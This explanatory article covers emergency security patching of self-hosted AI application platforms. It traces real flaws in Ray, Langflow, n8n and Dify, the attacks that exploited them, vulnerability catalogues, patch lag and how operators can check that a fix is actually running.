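# Emergency security patching of AI application platforms

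## What an AI application platform is and how a security fix reaches it

An AI application platform is software for building, connecting or serving AI models and agents. Langflow, Dify, n8n and Flowise let people assemble AI programs largely by joining boxes on a screen. Ray spreads heavy computing work, such as training a model, over many machines. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests from an organisation's programs to various model providers. Anyone can download these platforms and run them on their own server. Whoever does so is the operator of a self-hosted instance and has to keep it up to date. Since 2023, attackers have repeatedly exploited flaws in such platforms to run their own code on other people's servers. Emergency patching means closing such a flaw before attackers reach a given server, or as soon as possible afterwards.

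Suppose a small shop wants help with its customer email. In n8n or Langflow, an employee places three components on the screen: the shop's mailbox, its order database and a language model from a provider such as OpenAI. The employee can do this without writing code. When a message arrives, the platform reads it, looks up the customer's order, sends both to the model and saves the model's answer as a draft in the mailbox. The platform needs a token for the mailbox, a password for the database and an API key for the model, which is a secret string the provider uses to identify the account to charge. It keeps all three on the server between messages.

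### Why attackers want these servers

Langflow is designed to run code that its users write. Its documentation page *Security* describes it as a "code execution platform". Users can enter any Python code in the built-in editor, and it runs with full access to the Langflow process and the server's files and network. Langflow does not isolate users from one another within one process, so the operator is responsible for isolating them.

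Until recently, anyone with a Langflow account could write component code. The June 2026 text of Langflow's *Block custom components* says that every regular user effectively had code execution on the host, and that this was "expected behavior". Since version 1.13.2, only administrators can write component code by default, though an operator can restore the older rule.

Remote code execution (RCE), a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code on a server over the network, is among the most serious defects in most software. Platforms like Langflow are designed to run code, so the defect is often that the wrong person can do so. *Same Target, Different Playbooks* (Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, 2026) lists the first Langflow flaw known to have been attacked, CVE-2025-3248, as a missing authentication check. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity work for VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities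 attackers use.

The stored credentials also make the platform attractive to attackers. By default, n8n keeps its users' credentials, workflows and records of past runs in a database file on the server. According to n8n's guide *Install with Docker*, the encryption keys are in the same directory as this file. An attacker who can read that directory therefore has both the encrypted credentials and the keys to decrypt them.

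Many of these servers also began as experiments. Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular told The Stack (2026), a technology news site, that teams set up Langflow, Flowise, n8n and Dify throughout 2025 to try out agents. He said the teams put these tools on public addresses to demonstrate workflows and assigned nobody to patch them. Langflow made this easier with automatic login, a setting that signs every visitor in as administrator without a password. Sherlock's account is a consultant's impression, not a survey, but it fits the available count. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 7,000 exposed Langflow instances. "Exposed" means only that anyone on the public internet can reach the server. Reiter and colleagues, who looked for servers still open to known flaws, report hundreds.

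AI platforms remain a small part of what attackers target. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities, across all types of software, added to VulnCheck's list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Of these, 28 were in AI products and a third were in website content management systems. The full version of the study, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), includes Langflow, Dify, n8n, Flowise, Ray and LiteLLM among the AI products on the list.

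### Identifiers, scores and catalogues

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is the public identifier of one known vulnerability. Software vendors, open-source projects and research groups can gain authority to assign these numbers, and they can reserve a number while the flaw is still secret.

The CVSS score rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. NVD, the US National Vulnerability Database, labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 "high" and scores of 9.0 or above "critical". The score does not measure how likely an attack is. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, which owns the standard, states that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk". For example, attackers used the Langflow flaw CVE-2026-5027 even though its score of 8.8 was below critical.

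A proof of concept is code that demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Researchers often share it privately with the vendor to help fix the flaw. Publishing the code makes attacks more likely because attackers can adapt it, but publication does not show that any attacks have happened.

Operators can check two catalogues of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) for evidence of actual attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs the official one. CISA adds a flaw to CISA KEV if it has a CVE number and there is both reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy, normally an update. Under CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, an attack on a honeypot, a decoy server set up to record attacks, counts as evidence, but scanning for vulnerable servers or publishing a proof of concept does not.

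VulnCheck KEV is larger than CISA KEV, partly because VulnCheck lists exploited flaws whether or not a fix exists. It held more than 3,600 entries in May 2025, by VulnCheck's own count. *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, showed 1,713 entries in its late July 2026 copy of the CISA catalogue. The difference matters to anyone who waits for CISA before acting. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's honeypots recorded attacks on 61 newly exploited flaws, and Garrity found only 12 of them in CISA KEV. Another Langflow flaw, CVE-2025-34291, entered VulnCheck's catalogue in January 2026 and CISA's in May.

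### The path of a fix

A fix usually starts when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the developers, so that they have time to act before it becomes public. GitHub, the code-hosting site where Langflow and n8n post their security notices, offers a confidential channel for such reports. Its guide for developers, *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report*, gives 90 days as the customary time for dealing with a confirmed flaw, though there is no hard rule. According to GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities*, the researcher may publish anyway if the developers never reply or ask for too long a delay.

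The developers then fix the code, ideally in a private copy of the project. If the change is public, attackers may work out the flaw from it before users can install the fix.

The developers then publish a new version as a software package, a Docker image or both. A Docker image bundles the program with everything it needs to run, and a server uses it to start a running copy, called a container. If operators use several release lines, the developers may have to fix each one. In a bulletin from early 2026, n8n listed three fixed versions (1.123.22, 2.9.3 and 2.10.1) for the same set of flaws. A fix added to an older line is called a backport, and it lets operators patch without moving to a new major version during an emergency.

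A security advisory describes a flaw, the affected versions and the fix. Publishing one can trigger automatic alerts. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, GitHub reviews each advisory, adds it to a central database and may notify affected projects through its Dependabot service. The process can take up to 72 hours. These alerts go to code repositories that depend on the vulnerable package. Someone who simply downloaded and started a Docker image may have no such repository, and would then hear of the flaw only from release notes, the vendor's forum, the press or a government agency. Government alerts sometimes include temporary measures. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* advised operators who could not update immediately to consider restricting access to public form addresses or taking the server offline.

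Then the operator has to install the fix. For n8n under Docker, this means downloading the new image, stopping and removing the old container, and starting a new one. The old container keeps running the old code until it is replaced. The download can also fetch an outdated image. *N8n update via docker compose* (Bailly_1) describes a forum user who, years ago, ran the usual commands after the release of version 0.222.4 and found the server still on 0.222.3, because the image labelled "latest" was still the older one. Operators should therefore check the version number after the restart.

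### What the fix leaves behind

After the restart, the operator still has to check for an earlier break-in and replace the stored keys. The fix closes the security hole, but it does not delete programs that an attacker has already installed. It also does not disable copied keys, which a model provider or mail service will accept from anyone until the owner revokes them.

VulnCheck's canaries recorded both problems. Reiter and colleagues put a Langflow server online on 12 May 2026 with automatic login switched on. By 20 May, an attacker had used CVE-2026-5027 to get command-line access, and on 29 May the attacker scheduled a script to run every hour. The next day, the attacker ran a program that collected credentials and sent them to an outside server in about 20 seconds. Fixing the flaw on 31 May would not have prevented the theft.

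A second attacker used another canary to mine cryptocurrency, switched off the system's audit log and later broke in again through a different flaw. Fifteen minutes after the second break-in, the attacker saved a copy of the malicious program in the data volume. Docker keeps this storage area when an operator replaces a container, so a file hidden there survives an update along with the workflows and settings.

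In a June 2026 directive, CISA (2026) gave US federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws and told them to look for earlier break-ins in certain cases. CISA's reasoning, quoted in security vendor Elastio's *Patching Is Not Remediation. CISA Just Made That Federal Policy*, is that "Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor." The problem also affects non-AI software. In July 2026, attackers who had stolen cryptographic keys from Microsoft SharePoint servers kept their access after the patch, according to a CISA alert reported by ComplexDiscovery.

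An operator who replaces the keys before fixing the flaw and removing the intruder from the machine exposes the new keys too.

### Four intervals

Four lengths of time describe how an emergency unfolds. An invented example gives each of them a date.

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | A researcher reports the flaw privately | |
| 12 March | The vendor releases a fixed version | Report to fix: 10 days |
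| 16 March | The vendor publishes the advisory | Fix to disclosure: 4 days |
| 18 March | Someone observes the first attack | Disclosure to exploitation: 2 days |
| 30 March | The operator installs the fix | Fix to installation (patch lag): 18 days |

The server is in danger for 12 days, from the first attack on 18 March until installation on 30 March. This is the patch lag minus the two intervals before the attack (18 − 4 − 2 = 12). The vendor's ten days of repair work do not affect this figure. If the vendor had needed one day instead of ten, and everyone else had kept the same pace, every later date would fall nine days earlier and the danger would still last 12 days. An operator who installed the fix by 17 March would have avoided the danger.

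A server is in danger for longer if the first attack comes before the fix. With a first attack on 8 March, the same server is in danger for 22 days, and there is no update to install during the first four. Such early attacks are not rare. Of the 495 flaws in Garrity's count, 23% had evidence of exploitation dated on or before the day the CVE was published. That figure covers all software and is measured from the CVE record, which can come later than the vendor's own advisory. The first recorded attack also may not be the first, because earlier ones can go unnoticed.

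Vendors have some choice over how long to wait between releasing a fix and disclosing the flaw. n8n (2026) released a fix for a critical flaw on 18 November 2025 and told users about it in January. The company said it wanted to let customers update at their own pace and to lower the risk of widespread attacks. This delay helps operators who routinely install every release. Others see an ordinary new version and have no reason to hurry, while attackers can already study the changed code. GitHub advises developers to label security fixes in the release notes, because unlabeled fixes cause problems for people who depend on the software.

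Patch lag is the only interval that operators control, and they have reasons to delay patching. An update can break working workflows. In its 2025 documentation, n8n advised customers to update at least once a month, but to try each update on a test copy first. Langflow releases change the code of built-in components, and under one strict setting an upgrade blocks every saved workflow that uses a changed component until someone updates it. Across software in general, the median time to patch rose by 11 days in a year, according to *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, the security company Tenable's summary of an annual breach study.

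### Cloud versions and self-hosted instances

Some vendors also run the platform themselves and rent it to customers. These vendors install the fix on the instances they run, and can do so before publishing the advisory. When n8n announced the November flaw in January, it said it had already upgraded its cloud instances, but elsewhere in the same notice it promised cloud customers an upgrade within 12 hours. Self-hosted operators on versions 1.65 to 1.120.4 had to install the upgrade themselves.

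Cloud customers have not always received prompt updates. Under n8n's earlier policy, customers who did not update received a reminder after 120 days, and the company updated their instances after 150, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to update n8n cloud instance to the latest version (critical update)*. In *Manual upgrades in cloud with single instance owner*, one new customer complained of having to watch the release notes around the clock. The customer assumed that n8n would protect its own servers before announcing a serious flaw, but did not want to rely on an unwritten promise. n8n now commits to upgrading every cloud instance at least every two weeks, with one or two minutes of downtime each time, according to its page *Update your version*. Two weeks would still be slow for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, so cloud customers then depend on the vendor to act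 outside the normal schedule, as n8n did for the flaws in its early 2026 bulletin.

The operator of a self-hosted instance is responsible for every step, from noticing the advisory to replacing the keys. n8n's Docker guide recommends self-hosting only to expert users and warns that mistakes can lead to data loss and security problems, though it also shows how to start a server with two commands.

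## 2023 to autumn 2025: the first attacks on Ray and Langflow

By September 2023, attackers were running their own programs on other people's Ray servers. Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, made this public in March 2024 in *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, which describes the attacks as the first known to reach AI workloads through a flaw in AI infrastructure. The flaw, CVE-2023-48022, never received its own patch because Anyscale, which maintains Ray, does not consider it a flaw.

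### Job submission without a login

Ray joins machines into a cluster, which runs commands that people submit through an interface called the Jobs API. Anyone who can reach Ray's dashboard, the web page that shows what the cluster is doing, can also reach the Jobs API. Until late 2025, Ray could not check who was submitting a job, so anyone who found a dashboard on the internet could run commands on the machines behind it. Oligo found that many clusters ran with full administrator rights.

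The security firm Bishop Fox discovered the flaw in August 2023, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. The official record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), appeared on 28 November 2023. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8. It was one of five Ray vulnerabilities that Bishop Fox, the researcher Sierra Haex and the company Protect AI reported at about the same time. Anyscale fixed the other four but not this one.

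Anyscale gave its reasons two days later, in its blog post *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send, which the company calls remote code execution "as-a-service". One of the four fixed bugs let an attacker run code through the dashboard by sending a malformed web address. Anyscale agreed that this was a bug, but pointed out that anyone able to send that address could already submit the same code as a job. On this view, a firewall around the cluster should keep strangers from reaching Ray at all.

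The company had also considered adding a login but held back because it feared that users would rely on what might be only a "facade of security" and neglect the network. Ray's later documentation gives this fear some support. The access token that Ray introduced is one secret shared by every machine and user of a cluster. It never expires, and it crosses the network in plain text unless the operator adds encryption, according to Ray's page on token authentication. Ray also does not isolate jobs from one another, so a single stolen token gives access to the whole cluster. An operator who put a cluster on the internet because it had a token would be less safe than one who kept it behind a firewall with no token.

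Anyscale conceded in the same post that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication as a second layer of defence in a future release.

The company's reasoning is sound for people who are already inside the protected network, but the company offered no figures on how many operators had one.

### What Oligo found in 2024

Ray's dashboard shows a history of submitted jobs, so Oligo's researchers could read many of the commands that attackers had run. The oldest command they found dates from 5 September 2023, twelve weeks before the CVE record appeared. It opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's machine connects to the attacker's and gives the attacker a command line.

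Oligo counted hundreds of clusters under attackers' control, containing thousands of servers in total. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, dates this campaign from September 2023 to March 2024 and lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the affected sectors.

Most of the clusters Oligo identified already contained cryptocurrency miners or reverse shells. Mining suits these servers because many have graphics processors (GPUs), which are expensive to buy or rent. One attacker's account ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool, a group of miners who share their earnings. Oligo estimated that attackers might have taken over machines and computing power worth almost a billion dollars. This figure is the possible value of those resources, not a loss or the attackers' income. Oligo based it on clusters seen over a few weeks. At the time, renting one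 GPU machine from Amazon could cost $858,480 a year.

The evidence of theft is firmer for some data than for the rest. The job histories showed attackers copying files of password hashes, the scrambled form in which a system stores passwords. For most other secrets, Oligo found the credentials on machines that attackers controlled, where they could have read them. These included:

- passwords for production databases
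- private keys for logging in to other machines in the same cluster
- tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe
- tokens for Hugging Face, a site where companies store and share models
- access to cloud accounts

A Hugging Face token would let an attacker replace a company's model with an altered copy, which users would then download. Oligo presents this as a possibility and does not report a case.

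On 28 March 2024, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported a much lower count of 315 exposed hosts worldwide. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because a cluster normally has one dashboard however many machines it contains, and 315 dashboards would fit Oligo's "hundreds" of clusters. Censys could not see which version of Ray each host ran, but that hardly mattered for this flaw because no version then had a login.

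Anyscale responded with a tool for finding accidental exposure. According to Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, an operator runs a script on a machine in the cluster. The script lists the ports (numbered network entrances) that Ray uses and has an outside server try to connect to them. It can miss an exposed cluster if the operator's network forwards some other port to Ray, and it can give a false warning because it does not check what is responding. A larger problem was that only operators who already suspected exposure would run it.

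### How the "disputed" label hid the flaw

Many operators had no reason to suspect a vulnerability. The CVE record has carried the tag "disputed", which means one party disagrees with another's claim that an issue is a vulnerability. The CVE Program does not decide who is right. MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, an older guide from the organisation that maintains the CVE list, accepts that people may disagree about whether something is a vulnerability or "intended functionality". In such cases the record stays public, with a note giving the objection.

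Oligo reported that many vulnerability scanners ignored entries tagged as disputed. In 2024 it also found that the Ray flaw was missing from OSV, Google's database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, and asked why.

The explanation came in August 2025, when the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh raised the matter with OSV's maintainers. Leitschuh (2025) recounts in *Google’s OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* that their conversion program had been marking every disputed CVE as "withdrawn". The maintainers had wanted to avoid false alarms, and one of them acknowledged that they had confused "disputed" with "rejected", the status of a record that the CVE Program has cancelled. Changing one line of code corrected the rule and restored more than 500 advisories, including Ray's.

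GitHub's database had a similar gap. Its entry for the flaw, which OSV now republishes as *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), dates from 28 November 2023, but GitHub did not review it until 30 September 2025, after Leitschuh had submitted a correction. According to GitHub's *About Dependabot alerts*, only reviewed advisories trigger alerts. Teams whose projects depended on Ray would therefore have received no Dependabot warning about this flaw for 22 months, and attackers were active for most of that time.

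The version numbers in these records could also mislead operators. The NVD description lists only Ray 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, although the Jobs API had no login in any release of the period. GitHub's entry covers every version up to 2.49.2, but Ray had no token authentication until 2.52.0, so a scanner that relies on the entry would miss the releases between 2.49.2 and 2.52.0.

VulnCheck added the flaw behind ShadowRay to its catalogue of exploited flaws on 24 August 2024, five months after Oligo's report, but CISA had still not added it to its own catalogue in October 2025. Leitschuh attributes the omission to CISA's rule that a listed flaw must have a clear remedy, which this one lacked because the vendor refused to issue a patch. Saglam (2026) reports in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* that CISA later listed a different Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which an upgrade fixes. An operator who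 used the CISA catalogue as a list of urgent work would thus have seen nothing about the ShadowRay flaw, even though the attacks were public.

### ShadowRay 2.0

In early November 2025, Oligo found a second campaign against the same weakness. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) attributes the campaign to new attackers using the name IronErn440. Some evidence suggests that it began in September 2024.

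These attackers automated the search for victims. A cluster they controlled sent a small test job to other Ray dashboards around the world. Any server that ran the job contacted an address the attackers were watching, which showed them that the server was open. The attackers then sent it the full program, and the new victim joined the search. This created a botnet (a group of hijacked machines under common control) that could grow by itself. Inside each cluster, the attackers used Ray's own scheduling functions to start their program on every machine. They needed no further flaw to do this, because Ray is designed to distribute programs across machines.

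The attackers also tried to avoid detection. Their program took only about 60% of a cluster's processors, ran under names that looked like parts of the operating system and hid its GPU use from Ray's monitoring. It also shut down rival miners and blocked their mining pools. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from comments in the code that a language model had written parts of it.

The attackers stored their programs on GitLab, a code-hosting site, and infected machines checked there for updates every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November after a report from Oligo. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they had a new account within two hours. Such takedowns interrupt an attack but don't secure the exposed clusters.

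The attackers again mainly mined cryptocurrency. One cluster they controlled had more than a thousand active machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that the attackers also stole credentials giving full access to a company's production database, and used some clusters to flood other websites with connections. On another server, the attackers had access to 240 GB of compressed source code, AI models and datasets, several years of one company's work. The report does not establish that they copied these files.

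Oligo's most quoted figure from this campaign, the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet, is also its weakest. Lumelsky and Elbaz give it as more than 230,000 and elsewhere as more than 200,000. They took the count from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and note that some of the servers are honeypots. They confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or compromised and do not say how large it was. The growth is also uncertain. They describe it as tenfold in a caption, but in the text they compare the new figure with "the few thousand" of 2024, which would make the increase far larger. The figure is best taken as a rough upper limit on exposure, not as a count of the servers attackers had entered.

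### Anyscale's argument against the evidence

Even with the counts discounted, attackers in two campaigns more than a year apart found many clusters outside any protected network. This was partly due to Ray's own instructions. In 2024, Oligo pointed out that the official guide for installing Ray on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on all of a machine's network connections. With that setting, a permissive firewall is enough to make the dashboard public. Industry experts whom Oligo consulted did not know that the dashboard included a Jobs API.

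Anyscale's worry about a facade of security applies to operators who think about protection but rely on the wrong kind. Many of the victims seem not to have known there was anything to protect. A login enabled by default would have helped them most, and it would have stopped both campaigns at the first step, since the attackers had no credentials and looked for servers that required none. Anyscale was right that a login cannot replace a firewall, but for two years, operators who had failed to set up a firewall had no second layer of protection.

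During that time, operators had no update to install and could only change the setup around the software. Lumelsky and Elbaz recommend firewall rules, a private network address for the dashboard and, where people outside need access, a separate program in front of it that requires a login. These measures work, but operators, auditors and scanners can't confirm from a version number that they are in place, and nobody can measure patch lag for such a flaw.

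The promised authentication arrived in November 2025 with Ray 2.52.0, just as Oligo was publishing its second report. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote for Anyscale that it would "ship as an opt-out", which would mean it was on by default, but operators had to enable it themselves. Leitschuh reported this default as a vulnerability, and VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* gave it a score of 9.3. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025), the CVE Program cancelled the new number in December, after less than two weeks, because the default was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model" and because it conflicted with the existing record.

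Anyscale has since begun to turn on token login by default. Ray 2.59 does this for clusters on a single machine, and Ray 2.61 is to do it for all clusters. In late November 2026, the newest version on PyPI, the Python package index, was 2.60.1, so three years after the CVE record appeared, operators of clusters spanning several machines still had to turn on the login themselves.

### Langflow's code checker

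Missing access checks are a recurring fault in AI software. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 251 vulnerabilities disclosed since January 2024 in 18 projects for building and running AI systems. Of the 232 with enough published detail to compare, 13, in four projects, let attackers bypass access controls. Another nine, in five projects, came from loading model files that can contain harmful code. Projects that share no code can still contain the same mistake, because they offer similar functions and their developers solve similar problems. Attackers and defenders can therefore use one published flaw to search for others like it in different software. Dong and colleagues built a tool for such searches and used it to find more than 20 further vulnerabilities, 11 of which the developers had acknowledged.

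Langflow's CVE-2025-3248 closely resembles the Ray case. When a user writes a component in Langflow, the server can check the code for mistakes. A program can do this without running the code, but Langflow's checker passed it to exec, a Python function that runs text as a program, according to a researcher's post collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), a page from a company that tracks vulnerabilities. Even code that only defines a function can do harm this way, because Python runs parts of a definition as it reads it.

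Langflow's ordinary users could already run code on the server, so the checker gave them little that was new. It was dangerous because it also accepted requests from people who had not signed in, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on it. VulnCheck, the source of the CVE description, classified the flaw as missing authentication, while NVD classified it as code injection. The flaw scored 9.8, the same as Ray's.

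Langflow's vendor did not dispute the finding and fixed the flaw in version 1.3.0. Operators who could not upgrade could restrict network access to the server. The CVE record appeared on 7 April 2025. VulnCheck added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 12 April, according to Reiter and colleagues, so evidence of attacks existed within five days. CISA added it to its own catalogue on 5 May and gave US federal agencies until 26 May to apply the fix or stop using the product.

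Those three weeks were long compared with the speed of the attacks. An agency that patched on the last permitted day would have left its server open to attack for 44 days after VulnCheck's listing. Private operators had no deadline, and those who waited for the CISA entry got their signal 23 days later than those who followed VulnCheck.

Attackers used the flaw to add Langflow servers to botnets, according to a post on Intruder's page from the Hyderabad chapter of OWASP, a software security organisation. Even a test server with no valuable data is at risk, because a botnet can use its processor and internet connection.

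CVE-2025-3248 was the only Langflow flaw known to have been exploited before 2026. Langflow operators could fix it with a single upgrade to version 1.3.0, an option Ray's operators did not have for their flaw. Attackers were still using it to break into servers in 2026, more than a year after the fix. VulnCheck could still see hundreds of vulnerable Langflow servers that year. Many of them may never have been upgraded to 1.3.0, but the count also covers later Langflow flaws and does not separate them.

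## December 2025: Dify's emergency update for a flaw in React

The attacks on Ray and Langflow used weaknesses in the platforms' own code, but in December 2025 Dify's operators had to deal with a flaw in React, the code library used to build Dify's web interface and a large share of modern websites. On 3 December, React's developers disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-55182, which soon became known as React2Shell. It lets a stranger run code on the server and has a CVSS severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

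### How React2Shell works

React started as code that runs in the visitor's browser. Newer versions can also run part of an application on the server, through a feature called React Server Components. A page in the browser can then call a function on the server. React sends the call as a web request, which it decodes on the server back into a function call. React (2025) traces the flaw to this decoding step. An attacker can craft a request that makes the server run the attacker's code while React is decoding it.

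An attacker needed only a network connection to the server, not an account, so Dify's login page gave no protection. An application that supported Server Components could be vulnerable even if its developers had written no functions for the browser to call. Applications whose React code ran only in the browser were not affected.

Dify also uses Next.js, a framework for building websites with React. Next.js contains its own copy of the affected React code, and Dify's developers updated both React and Next.js. Dify 1.10.1, the release in use when the flaw became public, ran Next.js 15.5.6. Version 15.5.7 fixed the flaw in the 15.5 line.

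### Two days from disclosure to attack

The researcher Lachlan Davidson reported the flaw on 29 November to Meta, which created React. Meta confirmed it the next day. React's developers had a fix by 1 December and began testing it with hosting companies and open-source projects. They published the fix and the disclosure together on 3 December. React's users therefore had no time to update before the flaw was public, unlike n8n's users, who had weeks between the release of n8n's November fix and its explanation.

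According to *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), by the security company Rapid7, several people published attack programs that they said used the flaw, but nobody had shown that these early programs worked. An operator who tried one on a test server and saw nothing happen could have wrongly concluded that the server was safe. By 4:30 pm US Eastern time on 4 December, Rapid7 had confirmed that a working exploit was public. Davidson published another the next day. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities at 10 am Eastern on 5 December.

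*Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), by Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, describes attacks on a website whose software it does not name. An attacker installed a cryptocurrency miner on the site's server at 15:52 Japanese time on 5 December, about nine hours after Rapid7 confirmed the exploit and about eight hours before the CISA entry. Over the next two days, attackers added two backdoors, a second miner and a tool for controlling the server through a relay. The logs for those three days contain suspicious requests from more than 100 addresses.

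On the evening of 7 December, one of the site's users told the operator that somebody had replaced the page with a message in four languages urging the owner to patch CVE-2025-55182.

A day later, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet, counted more than 165,000 vulnerable IP addresses, according to Sophos' *React2Shell flaw (CVE-2025-55182) exploited for remote code execution*. The count covers all kinds of software built on React and does not show how many of the servers ran Dify.

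### How the fix reached Dify

React's announcement lists the affected frameworks, including Next.js, but not the products built with them. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned that any project bundling the vulnerable packages might be affected. Dify's operators could act on such warnings only if they knew which packages Dify contained. *React/Next.js Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS, made this easier by naming Dify and listing versions up to 1.10.1 as affected and 1.10.1-fix.1 as fixed.

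The flaw's numbering could also confuse operators. The CVE Program first gave it a separate number for Next.js, CVE-2025-66478, then rejected that number as a duplicate. Anyone searching for that number would find a rejected record, even though attackers were exploiting the flaw.

The change list in Dify's *v1.11.0* (2025) credits Dependabot, GitHub's automatic update service, with updating Next.js from 15.5.6 to 15.5.7. A developer then updated React to 19.2.1. Operators still needed a new Dify release to get these changes.

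That release, 1.10.1-fix.1, was available before 03:00 UTC on 9 December, and possibly much earlier. NSFOCUS lists the Dify versions in a notice dated 4 December, which would mean Dify responded within about a day, but NSFOCUS may have added them later.

When a flaw comes from software that a platform depends on, operators must also wait for the platform's developers to adopt the fix. React's fix was public on 3 December, but operators who relied on Dify's ready-made images could not install it until Dify released a version that included it. In the meantime, they could block public access to the web interface. Some hosting companies also filtered out malicious requests, though the React team warned users not to depend on this.

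Dify kept the emergency release small. Its release note lists only library updates, with the CVE number beside the React update. Such a release is less likely to break a working installation than one that adds features.

Some operators install Dify on Kubernetes, a server management system, using a package of settings that volunteers in Dify's user community maintain. These operators also had to wait for the volunteers to add the React fix to the package. NewReleases' *Release v0.34.0* shows that the volunteers first put the fix into a test version. The finished version also contained changes for Dify 1.10.1, and some operators had to change the ownership of stored files on their servers before using it.

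### What Dify told its operators

In a short forum notice titled *Security Update*, Dify wrote that its cloud service was not affected and that it had upgraded React to 19.2.1. It "encouraged" people with self-hosted instances to update to the latest release. The React team advised upgrading immediately.

The notice does not explain why the cloud service was unaffected. Dify may have patched the service before any attack, or the flaw may not have applied to the way the service ran. Either way, cloud customers had nothing to install. They do face other risks. OSV's *CVE-2026-41948* describes a 2026 flaw that let one customer access another's area.

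Operators hosting Dify themselves needed to know which release to install, but the notice did not include a version number. It linked to GitHub's advisory for the React packages, which is useful to developers but does not identify the Dify release. Dify had still not added a version number by 21 December. The only reply in the thread, which names version 1.11.1, seems to date from 13 January 2026, 41 days after React's disclosure.

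"Latest release" was ambiguous. In the forum thread *Dify web security vulnerability*, one user had upgraded to 1.10.1 and found the next day that the flaw was still there and that the Next.js version had not changed. When another participant pointed to a newer version on GitHub, the user replied, "Isn't the latest version 1.10.1? I'm using this version." The name 1.10.1-fix.1 is easy to mistake for 1.10.1, especially for someone who has just upgraded.

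Operators of older versions had a harder decision. In *The dify-web image has security vulnerabilities, dify version 1.4*, one user asked about version 1.4 and another reported the same problem with version 1.2. React and Next.js had both backported the fix to several release lines (seven for Next.js). For Dify, NSFOCUS lists the fix only in 1.10.1-fix.1 and later, so these users faced an upgrade across many releases.

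Some Dify operators may not have needed the update. NSFOCUS gives no lower limit for the affected Dify versions, but the flaw exists only from React 19.0 onwards. A copy of Dify old enough to contain an earlier React would be safe from this flaw, though not necessarily from others. To find out, operators had to look up which versions of React and Next.js their copy contained.

The forum also shows why people hesitate to upgrade. One thread describes a server error after an upgrade from Dify 1.9.2 to 1.10.0, and another describes plugins failing to install under 1.11.1. When the views were recorded, in late January 2026 or later, the server error thread had 962, nearly as many as the security notice's 1,037. These figures count page visits, not operators, and many people who run Dify never open the forum.

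### A completed upgrade with the old web image

Some operators who installed 1.10.1-fix.1 may have remained vulnerable. In the release note *v1.10.1-fix.1* (2025), Dify told everyone who had upgraded before 03:00 UTC on 9 December to check that the web service in their Docker configuration used the image `langgenius/dify-web:1.10.1-fix.1`. Dify called this check "critical" to closing the flaw.

Dify runs as several containers. One provides the web interface, and others handle requests, process documents or store data. A configuration file, `docker-compose.yaml`, specifies the image for each one. Only the web image contained the React fix. If the file listed the new version for the other services but an old one for the web service, the upgrade would finish without an error but leave the web service vulnerable.

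The developers did not say what had gone wrong, but their instruction suggests that the configuration file first supplied with the release named the wrong web image. That mistake might explain the complaint about an unchanged Next.js version, but the user reported upgrading to 1.10.1, which was vulnerable even with the correct image.

Operators could also produce the same mixture themselves. Dify's upgrade guide suggests saving a copy of a customised configuration file before downloading the new one. Anyone who then restores that copy to keep their own settings also restores the old image names.

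Dify's developers published an image for version 1.11.0, then replaced it with another under the same version number. They told anyone who had downloaded the first image to delete it and download the replacement. Docker Compose, the tool that starts Dify's containers, normally reuses an image already on the server if the name and version match, so an operator could have the right version number in the configuration file and still run the earlier build. Dify did not explain the replacement, which may have been unrelated to React.

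### Checking the running version

The configuration file shows what Docker should start next time. An operator also needs to know what is running now. On a Docker installation, three checks cover the problems that Dify's users met:

1. Open `docker-compose.yaml` and read the image name under the web service. For the emergency release it should end in `1.10.1-fix.1`.
2. Run `docker compose images` in the same directory. This lists the image behind each existing container, so it reveals a container that nobody replaced after the file changed.
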